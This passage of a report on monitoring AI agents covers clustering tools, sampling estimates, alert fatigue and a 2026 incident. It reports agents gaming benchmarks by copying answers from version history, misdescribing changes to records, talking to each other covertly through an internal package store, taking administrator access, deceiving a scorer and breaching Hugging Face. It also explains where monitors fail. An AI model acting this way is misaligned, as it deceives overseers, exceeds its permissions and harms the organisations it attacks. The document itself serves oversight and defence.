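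To estimate what the lawyers had missed, the researchers took random samples from parts of the database where they expected to find many relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that the documents came from outside their own searches. The estimate left out relevant documents elsewhere in the database, so 20 per cent is a maximum. The study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

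Wording caused most of the misses. One request concerned an accident, but many documents called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty". People who might have been at fault tended to choose the milder words. The minutes of one meeting began with somebody saying that everyone knew why they were there. In another search, the researchers found the same device under five names, and stopped after 40 hours because they ran out of time.

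The lawyers couldn't have noticed any of this from the documents they saw. They were excellent at recognising relevant documents, and their judgements were almost the same when they reviewed a set twice, but they couldn't list from memory everything in 350,000 pages. Most of the documents they received were useful, which may have made the searches look successful. Blair and Maron tested whether the lawyers were more easily satisfied when precision was high, but the difference was not statistically significant.

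The 20 per cent figure is a poor guide to today's assistants, because a language model would recognise that an "unfortunate situation" could be an accident. But a manager who sees only what her assistant found still can't tell what it missed, just as the lawyers couldn't. Agents' wording can also mislead, as when an agent that renumbers orders describes this as "cleaning up identifiers". And while the lawyers knew that there had been an accident, the manager may not know that anything has gone wrong.

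### Grouping records without preset categories

One way to find problems that nobody has asked about is to have software sort the records into groups and then read the descriptions of the groups. Anthropic built an early system of this kind, Clio, to study how people use its Claude models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model writes a short description of one feature of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done.
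2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A standard algorithm sorts the conversations into groups with similar numbers.
4. A model reads examples from each group and gives it a title and a summary.
5. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy and on a map, where staff can browse them.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, it put 94 per cent into the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

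Clio also found patterns that nobody could have seen in a single conversation. In one large group of conversations, many accounts were asking Claude for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to abuse the service, and removed them. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems when it first let Claude operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections.

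This method misses rare behaviour. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't pick out a single case of extreme misuse or prove that a behaviour is absent. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) reports that, in ordinary use, Clio also discards small groups to protect privacy, for instance those with fewer than 50 conversations. Anthropic turns this filter off when it searches for abuse.

The choice of feature in step 1 matters as much. If the manager's assistant groups transcripts by task, the agents that renumber orders will be in a large group called something like "importing sales data", along with the agents that import files properly. Grouping by how agents dealt with obstacles would separate the two, but someone has to think of grouping them that way. Felin and colleagues are right in this respect, because even a search without preset categories starts from an idea about what matters.

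Newer systems apply similar methods to agents. *TraceDance* (2026) uses Clio's approach to sort 20,000 agent sessions by subject and task, but relies on a predefined list of 28 kinds of bad behaviour for part of its evaluation. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoTraceGT, a system in which models invent the categories of behaviour. It copies a method from the social sciences. One model labels what happens in each transcript, a second groups the labels, and a third compares the groups with those from earlier batches. The process stops when new batches add almost no new categories.

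In three sets of transcripts that experts had already studied, AutoTraceGT found 74 to 91 per cent of the kinds of failure on the experts' lists. It also found some that the experts had no category for, such as agents that announced a change of plan and then didn't carry it out. Another model, GPT-5, matched AutoTraceGT's categories to the experts', so the figures depend partly on how it matched them.

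The stopping rule may end the analysis too early, because AutoTraceGT merges a new category into an old one whenever the two seem compatible. If it files renumbering under "repairs faulty data", it will count no new category and may treat the list as complete. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) describes a useful extra check, which is to apply the finished categories to material set aside earlier and see whether new ones appear. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) reports that when a model invents the labels, shuffling the data changes them. The manager could therefore run the analysis several times in different orders and look closely at any category that appears only once.

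### Comparing with a baseline

Unexpected problems can also show up as a difference between two sets of records. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that splits transcripts into single actions, has a model summarise each one, and places similar actions close together on a map. The tool then highlights the areas where one group of agents is much more active than the others. A person reads a few actions from each area and decides whether they are a problem.

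The researchers used Hodoscope to compare models on Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code removed from a software project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, looked through the project's version history unusually often. The history still contained the removed code, and the model was copying it. Nobody had reported this flaw in the test before. After the test's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50 to 18.8 per cent, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

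Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read to reach the first clear case of cheating. They used Commit0, SWE-bench, and ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that agents can pass only by cheating.

| Method of choosing actions | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Outlier detection | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random choice | 6 | 91 | 29 |

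The advantage over random choice is large in two of the three tests and smallest in the third, Commit0, the only one where the discovery was new. A reviewer who picked MiniMax-M2.5's actions at random would have needed to check only about six to find cheating, although she would have had to choose that model first. The figures also assume that the reviewer recognises cheating.

The manager could compare this month's actions with last month's in the same way, or ask her assistant what has changed. If agents began renumbering orders this month, the new actions should stand out, but many harmless changes will too, such as the effects of new till software. If agents have been renumbering orders since the company first used them, the two months will look alike. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that a behaviour found in very few transcripts may not form a visible cluster.

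### Looking for outliers

Outlier detection looks for rare problems by finding records that don't fit the usual patterns. On SWE-bench it did worse than random choice, even though the researchers had used the known answers to pick its best settings. Cheating made up 2 per cent of the model's actions there, and the cheating actions were all much alike. The method they tested couldn't distinguish such a cluster from actions that were merely odd. In general, outlier detection tends to miss bad behaviour once it becomes common, and it turns up many harmless oddities.

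### Reading at random, and what the sample says about the rest

A person who reads randomly chosen transcripts doesn't need to guess where the problems are. A small sample will usually miss rare behaviour, but it gives some idea of how much is still unseen.

Suppose somebody reads 500 random runs and lists every kind of behaviour in them. Twelve kinds appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a kind not yet on the list is the number of kinds seen once, divided by the number of runs:

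12 ÷ 500 = 0.024, or 2.4 per cent.

To see why this works, suppose one of the 500 runs had come last. It would have shown something new only if it contained a kind of behaviour that appears in none of the other 499. That is true of 12 runs, assuming that the 12 kinds seen only once appeared in different runs. The 501st run should be much like the others, so its chance of showing something new is about 12 in 500, or 2.4 per cent. Because 12 is a small number, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere between about 1 and 4 per cent.

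Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to his colleague I. J. Good, as reported in *STADS* (2018). Biologists use related methods to estimate how many species they haven't seen, and *STADS* applies the idea to undiscovered software faults.

In a company that runs 4,000 jobs a month, a 2.4 per cent chance means about 96 of next month's jobs will show behaviour that was not in the sample. The manager can't tell from the estimate whether those jobs involve odd file names or deleted records.

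The calculation also depends on two conditions. First, the 500 runs must be a random sample of the kind of work the agents will do next. The calculation no longer applies if the reader picked interesting runs or the company has since changed models. Second, the reader must recognise a new kind of behaviour when she sees it. If she takes renumbering for an ordinary repair, she won't add it to her list. If she overlooks four of the 12 rare kinds in this way, her estimate falls to 1.6 per cent, which makes the system look better understood than it is.

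Testers who check the estimate repeatedly and stop as soon as it looks good can also stop too soon, because the estimate will sometimes be low by luck. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, correct for this with an imaginary gambler who bets that new kinds of failure have become rare. The gambler wins a little after each run that shows nothing new and loses more after each new kind of failure. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence can stop when the gambler has 20 times the original stake, because a gambler who is wrong has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching that amount.

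Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 per cent, which is a fairly weak assurance. Having people check only some of a model's verdicts would reduce the human work to 896 checks but require nearly 9,000 sessions.

Even this result may be too optimistic about hidden problems. A model had already rated how successful each session was, and the researchers counted every session that scored 70 or more as free of failures, which left only about a fifth to examine. They would probably have excluded a session that sent out a report on time but counted some orders twice.

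### Asking the assistant what to ask

The manager can also ask her assistant which questions to ask. Transluce encourages people to use Docent to look for new behaviours as well as known ones. An assistant may be able to describe many kinds of failure that she has never heard of, and it can suggest dozens of questions in a minute. It could easily suggest comparing the sales reports with the bank receipts.

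But the assistant can only suggest problems it recognises. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent looked through a project's history for the answer to a SWE-bench task. The model called it "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after reading a report about that kind of cheating. An assistant could similarly miss the problem with renumbering orders, because adding a letter or digit was the right repair for Norway.

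Giving the assistant examples of what to look for can help or harm. When Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to a model's instructions, two weaker models became better at detecting cheating, but a stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini, got worse. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, it caught 86 per cent of the cheating without the examples and 58 per cent with them. The researchers suggest that the examples may have led it to focus on those particular tricks. As in the manager's case, a more specific question can make the assistant miss more.

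### What remains out of reach

People can find problems they have not already thought of. Anthropic's staff found the coordinated accounts, and Zhong and colleagues found the flaw in Commit0, without asking about either. Exploring can also lead to better questions. OpenAI's investigators wrote the sweep that found the falsified records only after coming across some examples. The manager should therefore start with the groupings, the comparison with last month and a random sample, then write her specific questions.

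These methods are much worse at finding a problem that is rare and looks harmless. Suppose that in one of 4,000 runs, an agent deletes a record of who approved a payment and describes this as tidying up. One case is too few to form a group or to change the monthly totals noticeably. A random sample of 500 runs has a 12.5 per cent chance of including it. Outlier detection might list it alongside many oddities that don't matter, but the manager would still have to see why this one does.

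She can measure part of what she is missing. A colleague could add various kinds of misconduct to 20 transcripts, without telling her or the assistant which kinds. If she finds 15 of the 20, she has some evidence that her methods work on problems she hasn't imagined. But the colleague had to imagine the misconduct, so the test may leave out the problems that are hardest for anyone at the company to think of.

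## What happened when intelligence analysts had too much to read?

Long before AI agents existed, intelligence analysts had to explain events from more documents than they could read. *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 2001) describes an American analyst who had 24 hours to report everything his agency knew about the command structures of a country that none of its analysts had been following. A keyword search returned 42,000 documents. He estimated that he could scan 15,000 in a day, about a third of them.

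Even an analyst who could scan all 42,000 might have failed. Patterson and her colleagues define data overload as extreme difficulty in finding the small part of a vast body of data that matters to a problem, and in assembling it into a coherent account. What matters depends on the context, which can change after the data come in. Until 1996, Laurent Kabila was a minor opposition figure in Zaire, and most analysts would have considered reports about him unimportant. Then he led the rebellion that took over the country, and his old ties to the leaders of Uganda and Rwanda helped explain its success.

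### Why removing data doesn't solve the problem

A filter set up in 1995 would probably have dropped the reports on Kabila. The same difficulty arises in nuclear power plants, where one type of accident is hard to diagnose because the crucial reading is one that operators can usually ignore. Designers can let people retrieve what the filter hides, but that helps only those who already have a reason to look.

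Summaries have a similar weakness, since the reader depends on the software's choice of what to keep. Automating that choice doesn't make it easier. In the mid-1980s, engineers connected diagnostic programs directly to the sensors of working machinery. The programs investigated every change in every reading and soon became overloaded. They had worked before only because people chose which findings to give them. The engineers had to add a step that picked out unexpected changes and expected changes that didn't happen.

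Highlighting is safer because it leaves the rest of the data in view. But an alarm with a fixed threshold will often go off when nothing is wrong, and people may learn to ignore it. Software that places similar documents close together on a map may lead readers to see meaning in accidental closeness.

In *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (1998), Woods, Patterson and Roth argued that designers should first arrange data to show the relationships, events and contrasts that matter in a particular line of work, so that people can then choose what to examine. For the manager in the sales report example, this might mean a timeline of every safeguard, showing which agent changed it and which reports relied on it afterwards. Somebody still has to decide that safeguards are worth a timeline, so this approach works best for systems that people already understand fairly well.

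Language models judge what matters in a given context far better than the software of 1998 did, but somebody has to give them that context, as CAISI's staff found when they searched for cheating.

### Explaining the loss of a rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and self-destructed less than a minute after lift-off, destroying the four Cluster scientific satellites it carried. Its guidance software came from the slower Ariane 4. The value for the rocket's horizontal velocity grew too large for the space the software allowed for it. The main and backup guidance units both shut down, and the rocket's controls treated their diagnostic messages as steering data.

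Patterson and colleagues asked ten professional analysts with 7 to 30 years of experience to prepare a short spoken briefing on when the accident happened, why, and with what immediate effects. None of them specialised in the subject, though most had some related expertise. Each had three to four hours and a database of about 2,000 documents, mostly press reports, which they could search by keyword and sort by date. About 60 per cent of the documents dealt with the causes or effects of the accident. The researchers had identified nine documents as especially informative.

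The results cover eight of the ten analysts. One of the remaining two studied the wrong satellite failure, and the other wouldn't finish without a printer because he compared documents by laying them side by side and marking them.

All eight analysts narrowed their first search until it returned a manageable number of documents, between 22 and 419, then chose what to open by title and date. They opened between 4 and 29 documents and based their briefings mainly on one to four of them. Every analyst missed some of the nine best documents without knowing it, much as Blair and Maron's lawyers had misjudged their searches. Titles were little help in choosing. "Board faults Ariane 5 software" was one of the nine, while "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board findings" was a short abstract with little information.

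The researchers grouped the analysts by whether the documents they relied on most included any of the nine. They then checked each briefing against 20 facts about the accident.

| Average per analyst | Relied on at least one of the nine (4 analysts) | Relied on none (4 analysts) |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 78 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Documents opened | 22 | 7 |
| Facts stated correctly | 9 | 7.5 |
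| False statements | 0 | 1.5 |

(Patterson and colleagues give 11 as the average number of correct facts in the first group, but their own figures for the four analysts average 9.)

The groups had almost the same average experience, and the researchers think persistence best explains the difference. That is a reasonable guess, but the comparison covers only eight people, who chose for themselves how long to read. One analyst who relied on none of the nine made no false statements.

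The deadline may also have mattered less than it seems, because the longest analysis took 96 minutes and the analysts decided for themselves when they had read enough. One analyst with 18 years of experience ended up with 29 search results, none of them among the nine. He opened four documents, relied on a news report from the day after the accident, and blamed a fault in the steering. He rated his confidence at three out of five and said that a second independent source would raise it to four. But another report from that week could easily have agreed with the first and missed the software error too. He also thought his briefing was good enough for his immediate superior on a minor matter, so the analysts might have read more if the stakes had been higher.

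### How careful people came to say false things

Patterson and colleagues traced the false statements to three sources, and found an example of each.

| Source of the error | What an analyst concluded | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption | Insurance would cover the lost satellites | The satellites were uninsured |
| A wrong report | The guidance system had reset in flight and sent false data | It had shut down and sent diagnostic messages |
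| An outdated report | The satellite programme was over | All four satellites would be rebuilt |

The analyst who repeated the wrong report later opened a document that contradicted it, but by then he was reading about the testing of the software and gave no sign of noticing. He stopped reading because, judging by the remaining titles, "it doesn't look like anybody will have any different opinions". A colleague read the same two documents but noticed that the wrong report conflicted with a third. The colleague correctly chose the third because it was later, came from a more authoritative source and was not a translation.

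Relying on an outdated report was the hardest error to catch. Just after the accident, a project scientist said the project would end. A month later, there was talk of rebuilding one satellite, and after seven months the press reported that all four would be rebuilt. Two independent sources from the first week would have agreed, so the usual rule of finding a second source would not have helped. Few analysts looked for updates.

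An AI assistant could read all 2,000 documents in minutes, so it would not need to select them by title. It could still make all three errors. It might fill a gap with what is usually true of satellites, accept a confident technical account, or give a prediction from June the same weight as a decision from the following January.

The analysts were also working with other people's interpretations. Patterson and colleagues had expected them to collect observations and compare possible explanations, but they mostly compared reports whose writers had already explained the accident. A manager who reads agents' closing comments is in the same position. If three agents write that the Norwegian import is fixed, and all three learnt it from agent B's message, she has only one source.

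In a follow-up report, *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst* (2001), Patterson, Woods and colleagues proposed nine design ideas, including software that points out problems with a user's searches, tracks conflicting statements and looks for updates. They presented these as animated mock-ups, so it remained unclear whether working versions would have prevented the errors.

### Sources, confidence and competing hypotheses

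Intelligence agencies also try to prevent such errors with rules. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American analysts, requires them to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain how uncertain they are. It gives numerical meanings to words such as "likely", which means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. It treats confidence separately, because an analyst can think an event likely on very weak evidence. After the false reports of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, a 2004 law also called for alternative analysis, in which other people challenge a conclusion.

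The sourcing rule might have caught the mistake about insurance, since the analyst had no document to cite for it. It would have done little to catch the one about the satellite programme, because the analyst could cite a real article quoting a scientist who worked on the programme.

The best-known formal method is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This discourages people from collecting support for their first idea. Applied to the rocket, a simplified version looks like this:

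| Evidence | Mechanical failure alone | Software failure alone |
|---|---|---|
| The engine nozzles swivelled abnormally | Fits | Fits |
| Both guidance units shut down almost together | Fits poorly | Fits |
| The rocket rolled unexpectedly during its ascent | Fits | Does not fit |

The first row doesn't help choose between the explanations, although someone considering only one of them might see it as strong support. The second points to software, because two separate units are unlikely to fail at the same moment. The third doesn't fit, because the rolling came from an unrelated mechanical problem. An analyst who had to pick one explanation would have left out part of the truth. Failures in agent systems can also have several causes, so an assistant that fills in such a table should include combinations of causes.

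The method has little experimental support. Paul Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that it reduced bias towards a favoured explanation, but only among participants with no professional experience of analysis. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts who had just learnt the method with others from the same intake who had not. On a probability problem with a known answer, the trained group was better at judging which information was useful but slightly less accurate in its conclusions. Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel found in 2019 that trained analysts often skipped steps, and that evidence that the method reduced bias was mixed.

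Mandel and his co-authors got better results with simple arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged several analysts' answers. This cut the average error by 61 per cent.

These experiments gave participants the evidence, so they tested how people weigh evidence, not whether they find it. Most of the false statements about Ariane arose because the analysts hadn't opened certain documents, and a table comparing explanations can't include evidence from documents the analyst hasn't read. So a manager who asks her assistant to compare competing explanations should first ask which records it searched and which it left out.

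### What agencies do with AI

American agencies now use language models for some of this reading. In 2024 the Associated Press reported that thousands of analysts were using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises unclassified material, adds notes on its sources and answers follow-up questions. In June 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, said that AI had checked files on the assassination of John F. Kennedy for material that should stay secret, much faster than people could have by reading every page.

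The Kennedy files are the easier case because officials can list in advance much of what should stay secret. But an analyst who asks Osiris what is new in a country can't describe the next Kabila in advance. Neither the number of users nor the time saved shows how often such tools miss something important. An agency could measure this by repeating the Ariane exercise with a less famous accident. It would give an assistant to half the analysts and score both groups on the same list of facts.

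### How agent records differ

Agent records have some advantages over press reports. An assistant can usually check an agent's account against the commands in its transcript. To test an explanation, a company can sometimes rerun a job with one thing changed, whereas nobody could launch Ariane 501 again. It can also give every record a reliable date and keep a history of every safeguard, which would make updates much easier to find than in a collection of news articles.

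Unless somebody does this, outdated information will remain a problem. On Monday, an agent might record that it has switched the duplicate check back on. If another agent switches it off on Thursday, the Monday entry is still accurate about Monday, but an assistant that finds only that entry will tell the manager that her reports are safe. She couldn't learn of the change from Monday's transcript, just as the analysts couldn't have learned from the June articles that the satellites would be rebuilt.

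When a company doubles the number of its agents, it gets roughly twice as many records and twice as many decisions that may need explaining. By contrast, the press could write another thousand articles about Ariane 501, and there would still be only one accident to explain. Managers also have less time than intelligence analysts to become experts. Patterson and colleagues say an analyst needs about seven years, and few companies will run the same agents for nearly that long.

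## Can assistants raise the alarm without being asked?

A manager who doesn't know what to ask would be better off with an assistant that reports problems on its own. The assistant could read every run as soon as the run finishes and message her when something looks seriously wrong. She would then hear about the renumbered orders without having to ask about them, if the assistant recognised them as a problem.

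She would also get many other messages. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts, including real ones, after receiving many that were false or trivial.

### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs in a month, and 100 of those runs are serious. A detector catches 99 per cent of the serious runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

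- true alerts: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- false alerts: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Only about one alert in 100 is real. If each takes half an hour to check, the alerts will keep 30 people busy full-time.

The checking could still be worth the money. At $100 an hour, it costs about $505,000, or $5,100 for each serious run found. A company that expects to lose $100,000 from every serious run it misses should pay for it. But this assumes that staff read the ten-thousandth alert as carefully as the first. They may not, because someone who has just closed a hundred false alarms in a row has good reason to expect another.

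For a base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f* (the share of harmless runs that the detector flags), the precision of the alerts is

*rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Half of the alerts are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector can then wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless runs, one hundredth of the rate in the example.

### What it costs to send fewer alerts

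A company can cut the number of alerts without building a better detector. The invented figures below illustrate what it might give up.

| Method | Items for people to read | Serious runs among them | Serious runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 10,098 alerts | 99 | 1 |
| Stricter threshold | 1,080 alerts | 80 | 20 |
| Second review by a model | 589 alerts | 89 | 11 |
| Grouping similar alerts | 300 groups | 69 | 31 |

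A detector usually gives each run a score and sends an alert if the score passes a threshold. In the second row, the company has raised the threshold, so the detector catches 80 per cent of the serious runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others.

In the third row, a second model rereads all 10,098 alerts and passes on 90 per cent of the real ones and 5 per cent of the false ones. This looks like the best option, but the 5 per cent may be too low. The false alerts are runs that the first model wrongly flagged, and a similar model may flag them again for the same reasons.

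In the last row, software sorts the alerts into 300 groups, putting together alerts that seem to share a cause, and a person opens one alert from each group. If it is a false alarm, she closes the whole group. Of the 99 real cases, 30 were in groups she closed. She could open three alerts per group, but that would triple the reading.

The table also assumes that people recognise every serious run they are shown. Suppose they recognise only 40 per cent when one alert in 100 is real, but 90 per cent when about one in 13 is. They would then find 40 serious runs with the original detector and 72 with the stricter threshold, even though the stricter threshold flags fewer serious runs. Whether this happens in practice depends on how strongly false alarms affect people's attention, which researchers have studied most closely in hospitals.

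### Doctors who click past warnings

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's allergies and other drugs, and may show a warning. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research on these warnings in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of them.

A doctor may be right to override an alert, for example if the patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble. Karen Nanji and colleagues reported in 2018 that clinicians at one hospital overrode about 73 per cent of drug alerts. The researchers judged about 60 per cent of those overrides appropriate, which still leaves many warnings that the clinicians should have heeded.

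In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied the records of primary care clinicians to find the cause of alert fatigue. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder in the same visit, and it also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. But the researchers found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert. This suggests that much of what looks like fatigue is a sensible reaction to alerts that tell clinicians nothing new. The study was observational, however, and visits with many reminders may differ in other ways.

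False alarms seem to do less harm when people can check them at a glance. Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 warnings to air traffic controllers that two aircraft were getting too close. Although 45 per cent were false, the researchers found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more of the true ones. Controllers had often acted before the warning, because they could see the aircraft on their own screens. A manager can't watch a thousand agents on a screen, so her position is closer to the doctor's.

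Hospitals have tried to make important warnings stand out. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals in 2009 that used the same information about drug interactions. One sorted its alerts by severity, and the other showed them all in the same way. Clinicians accepted 29 per cent of moderately severe alerts at the first hospital and 10 per cent at the second. Doctors could override these alerts at both hospitals. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe alerts at the first hospital and 34 per cent at the second, but this gap partly reflects the first hospital's software, which didn't allow doctors to continue after those alerts. The study wasn't an experiment, so other differences between the hospitals may have contributed to the results.

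Brian Strom and colleagues ran a randomised trial of an alert that was nearly impossible to override. It appeared when a clinician tried to combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. Clinicians who got the alert dropped the order 57 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because false alarms had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

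### True alarms that don't matter

Security teams also receive very large numbers of alerts. In a study published in 2024, Limin Yang and colleagues analysed four years of network alerts from one security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. They counted 115 million alerts and 44 successful attacks, or about 2.6 million alerts per attack, although one attack can set off many alerts.

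Most of these alerts were not detector errors in the usual sense. Many came from real attacks that failed, for instance because the organisation had already fixed the flaw. Others were benign triggers, where the detector correctly flags an action that has an innocent explanation, such as an administrator running a scan. Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed and interviewed security analysts in 2022 and likewise found that many of the alerts analysts called false positives were benign triggers. An analyst has to know what is normal in the organisation to recognise a benign trigger.

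Agent logs will produce many benign triggers too, such as an agent switching off the duplicate check for a stocktake, which the company allows.

Software can supply some of the missing context. NoDoze, a 2019 system built by Wajih Ul Hassan and colleagues, links each alert to the events before and after it and ranks alerts by how unusual the whole chain is. In a test at a company, it cut false alarms by 84 per cent. The same cut in the earlier example would leave 1,600 false alerts. If no real alerts were lost, the share of alerts that are real would rise from one in 100 to one in 17.

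### The alarm at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face already had the kind of assistant the manager wants. A language model sorted its security alerts, and Hugging Face says that correlating several signals exposed the attack. But the alarm apparently took too long to reach people.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is the company's technical timeline, published on 27 July. Two summaries of it agree that the alert's severity was set too low, but they disagree about whether the system connected the signals. ZenML, a software vendor, reports in *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) that an AI agent combined the signals correctly but misjudged how critical they were, so the system didn't contact the on-call staff. noze, an IT firm, reports in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* that the signals never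 came together into a single picture during the attack. Hugging Face's own disclosure fits ZenML's version better. If that version is right, the AI linked scattered evidence, which people find hard, but didn't judge it urgent enough to contact anyone.

The delay mattered because the attack moved fast and fell on a weekend. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. By 22:43, noze reports, one stolen credential had given them administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters, or groups of servers. Nearly two thirds of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions took place that weekend. A call soon after the first command would have given responders several hours to prevent the worst of the attack.

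Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This helps only if the system rates the signal as high severity, which it reportedly failed to do. According to ZenML, the company now also treats certain kinds of behaviour as critical, so the severity rating should depend less on the AI's overall impression.

The early signs may have been hard to rate. SANS's *SEC536*, a course description from a security training organisation, says that the reconnaissance appeared as low-confidence probes, each too weak to trigger an escalation. Linking such probes can make the evidence much stronger. Suppose one visitor in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers are three times as likely as others to send a certain odd request. After one such request, the odds that the visitor is an attacker are still only about 3 to 10,000.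 After ten, they are 3¹⁰ to 10,000, or about 6 to 1. This calculation treats the requests as independent evidence. Ten identical requests from a faulty program are little more evidence than one, so the assistant also has to judge how far the signals are connected.

Attackers who use AI will also increase the amount of records to review. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's staff as saying that AI agents increase both the number of paths an attacker can test and "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

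### The alarm that OpenAI's staff answered

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, to post messages to each other and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

Responders may have thought harmless activity had set off the first alert, since the agents were taking a hacking test and scanning a network is an ordinary part of hacking. Only the later investigation showed how much the agents' communication mattered. The agents' heavy use then made Artifactory unavailable, and on 5 July a second alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had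 created a new message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes an even earlier one from late May, when an internal team saw models reach the open internet from their test environment. OpenAI says that when its incident response leaders dealt with the July alert, they didn't know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant.

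The company's main remedy is to have models monitor the agents' recorded reasoning. It says its current monitors, if they had been running, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about trying to deceive the scorer, and because OpenAI found that a related tool, which reviews risky actions before agents take them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it tested.

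But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and says that hindsight has improved its detection of this behaviour. It doesn't report how many false alarms the monitors would have sent in the same weeks. Staff would probably have taken the warning seriously if it had been the only alert that month, but might have treated it like the alert of 27 June if it had been one of several hundred.

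Küsters makes a similar objection in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. He argues that being able to detect misconduct in one run is different from running an alarm system across millions of runs, and concludes that monitoring agents' reasoning offers little practical protection. The base-rate calculation supports his distinction but not quite his conclusion, because a second review can remove most of the false alarms, though it also removes some real ones. Whether that is good enough depends on error rates that OpenAI hasn't published.

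OpenAI now also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Under this rule, the staff who were unsure on 27 June would have had to pause the run, though they might instead have wrongly concluded that it was harmless.

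Like the nearly unavoidable drug warning, the rule has a drawback. If staff received 589 alerts a month, as in the second-review example, and couldn't settle a fifth of them in time, they would have to pause work 118 times a month. People under pressure to keep experiments running could start to dismiss alerts as false too readily.

### Who decides what matters?

Better assistants will reduce one kind of useless alert, the false alarm. A model that reads a transcript more accurately will make fewer claims about things that didn't happen, and it can also learn which exceptions the company allows. If false alarms are rare enough, the manager might get two alerts a week and read both carefully.

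An assistant that identifies events correctly must still decide which ones deserve the operator's attention. Suppose one agent sends a report an hour late to avoid counting orders twice, and another sends it on time with the wrong total. Which of these should interrupt her weekend depends on who uses the report and what they do with it. A more capable assistant can guess her priorities better, but she will still see only the events it guessed she would care about.

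Companies already leave most of this judgement to machines. Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, and software settles all but about 50 of them. Relying on software this much is probably unavoidable, but a company that never looks at the dismissed transcripts can't tell whether the remaining 50 were the right ones. Staff also need to read some of the dismissed transcripts and a few runs that raised no flag.

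Feedback can make the problem worse. The manager will probably want her assistant to learn from the alerts she dismisses. If OpenAI had trained a monitor on its staff's decisions in June, the examples of what not to report would have included agents using Artifactory as a message board. A monitor trained on hasty or mistaken dismissals will repeat them, so people will see fewer of the alerts that could have led them to correct it.

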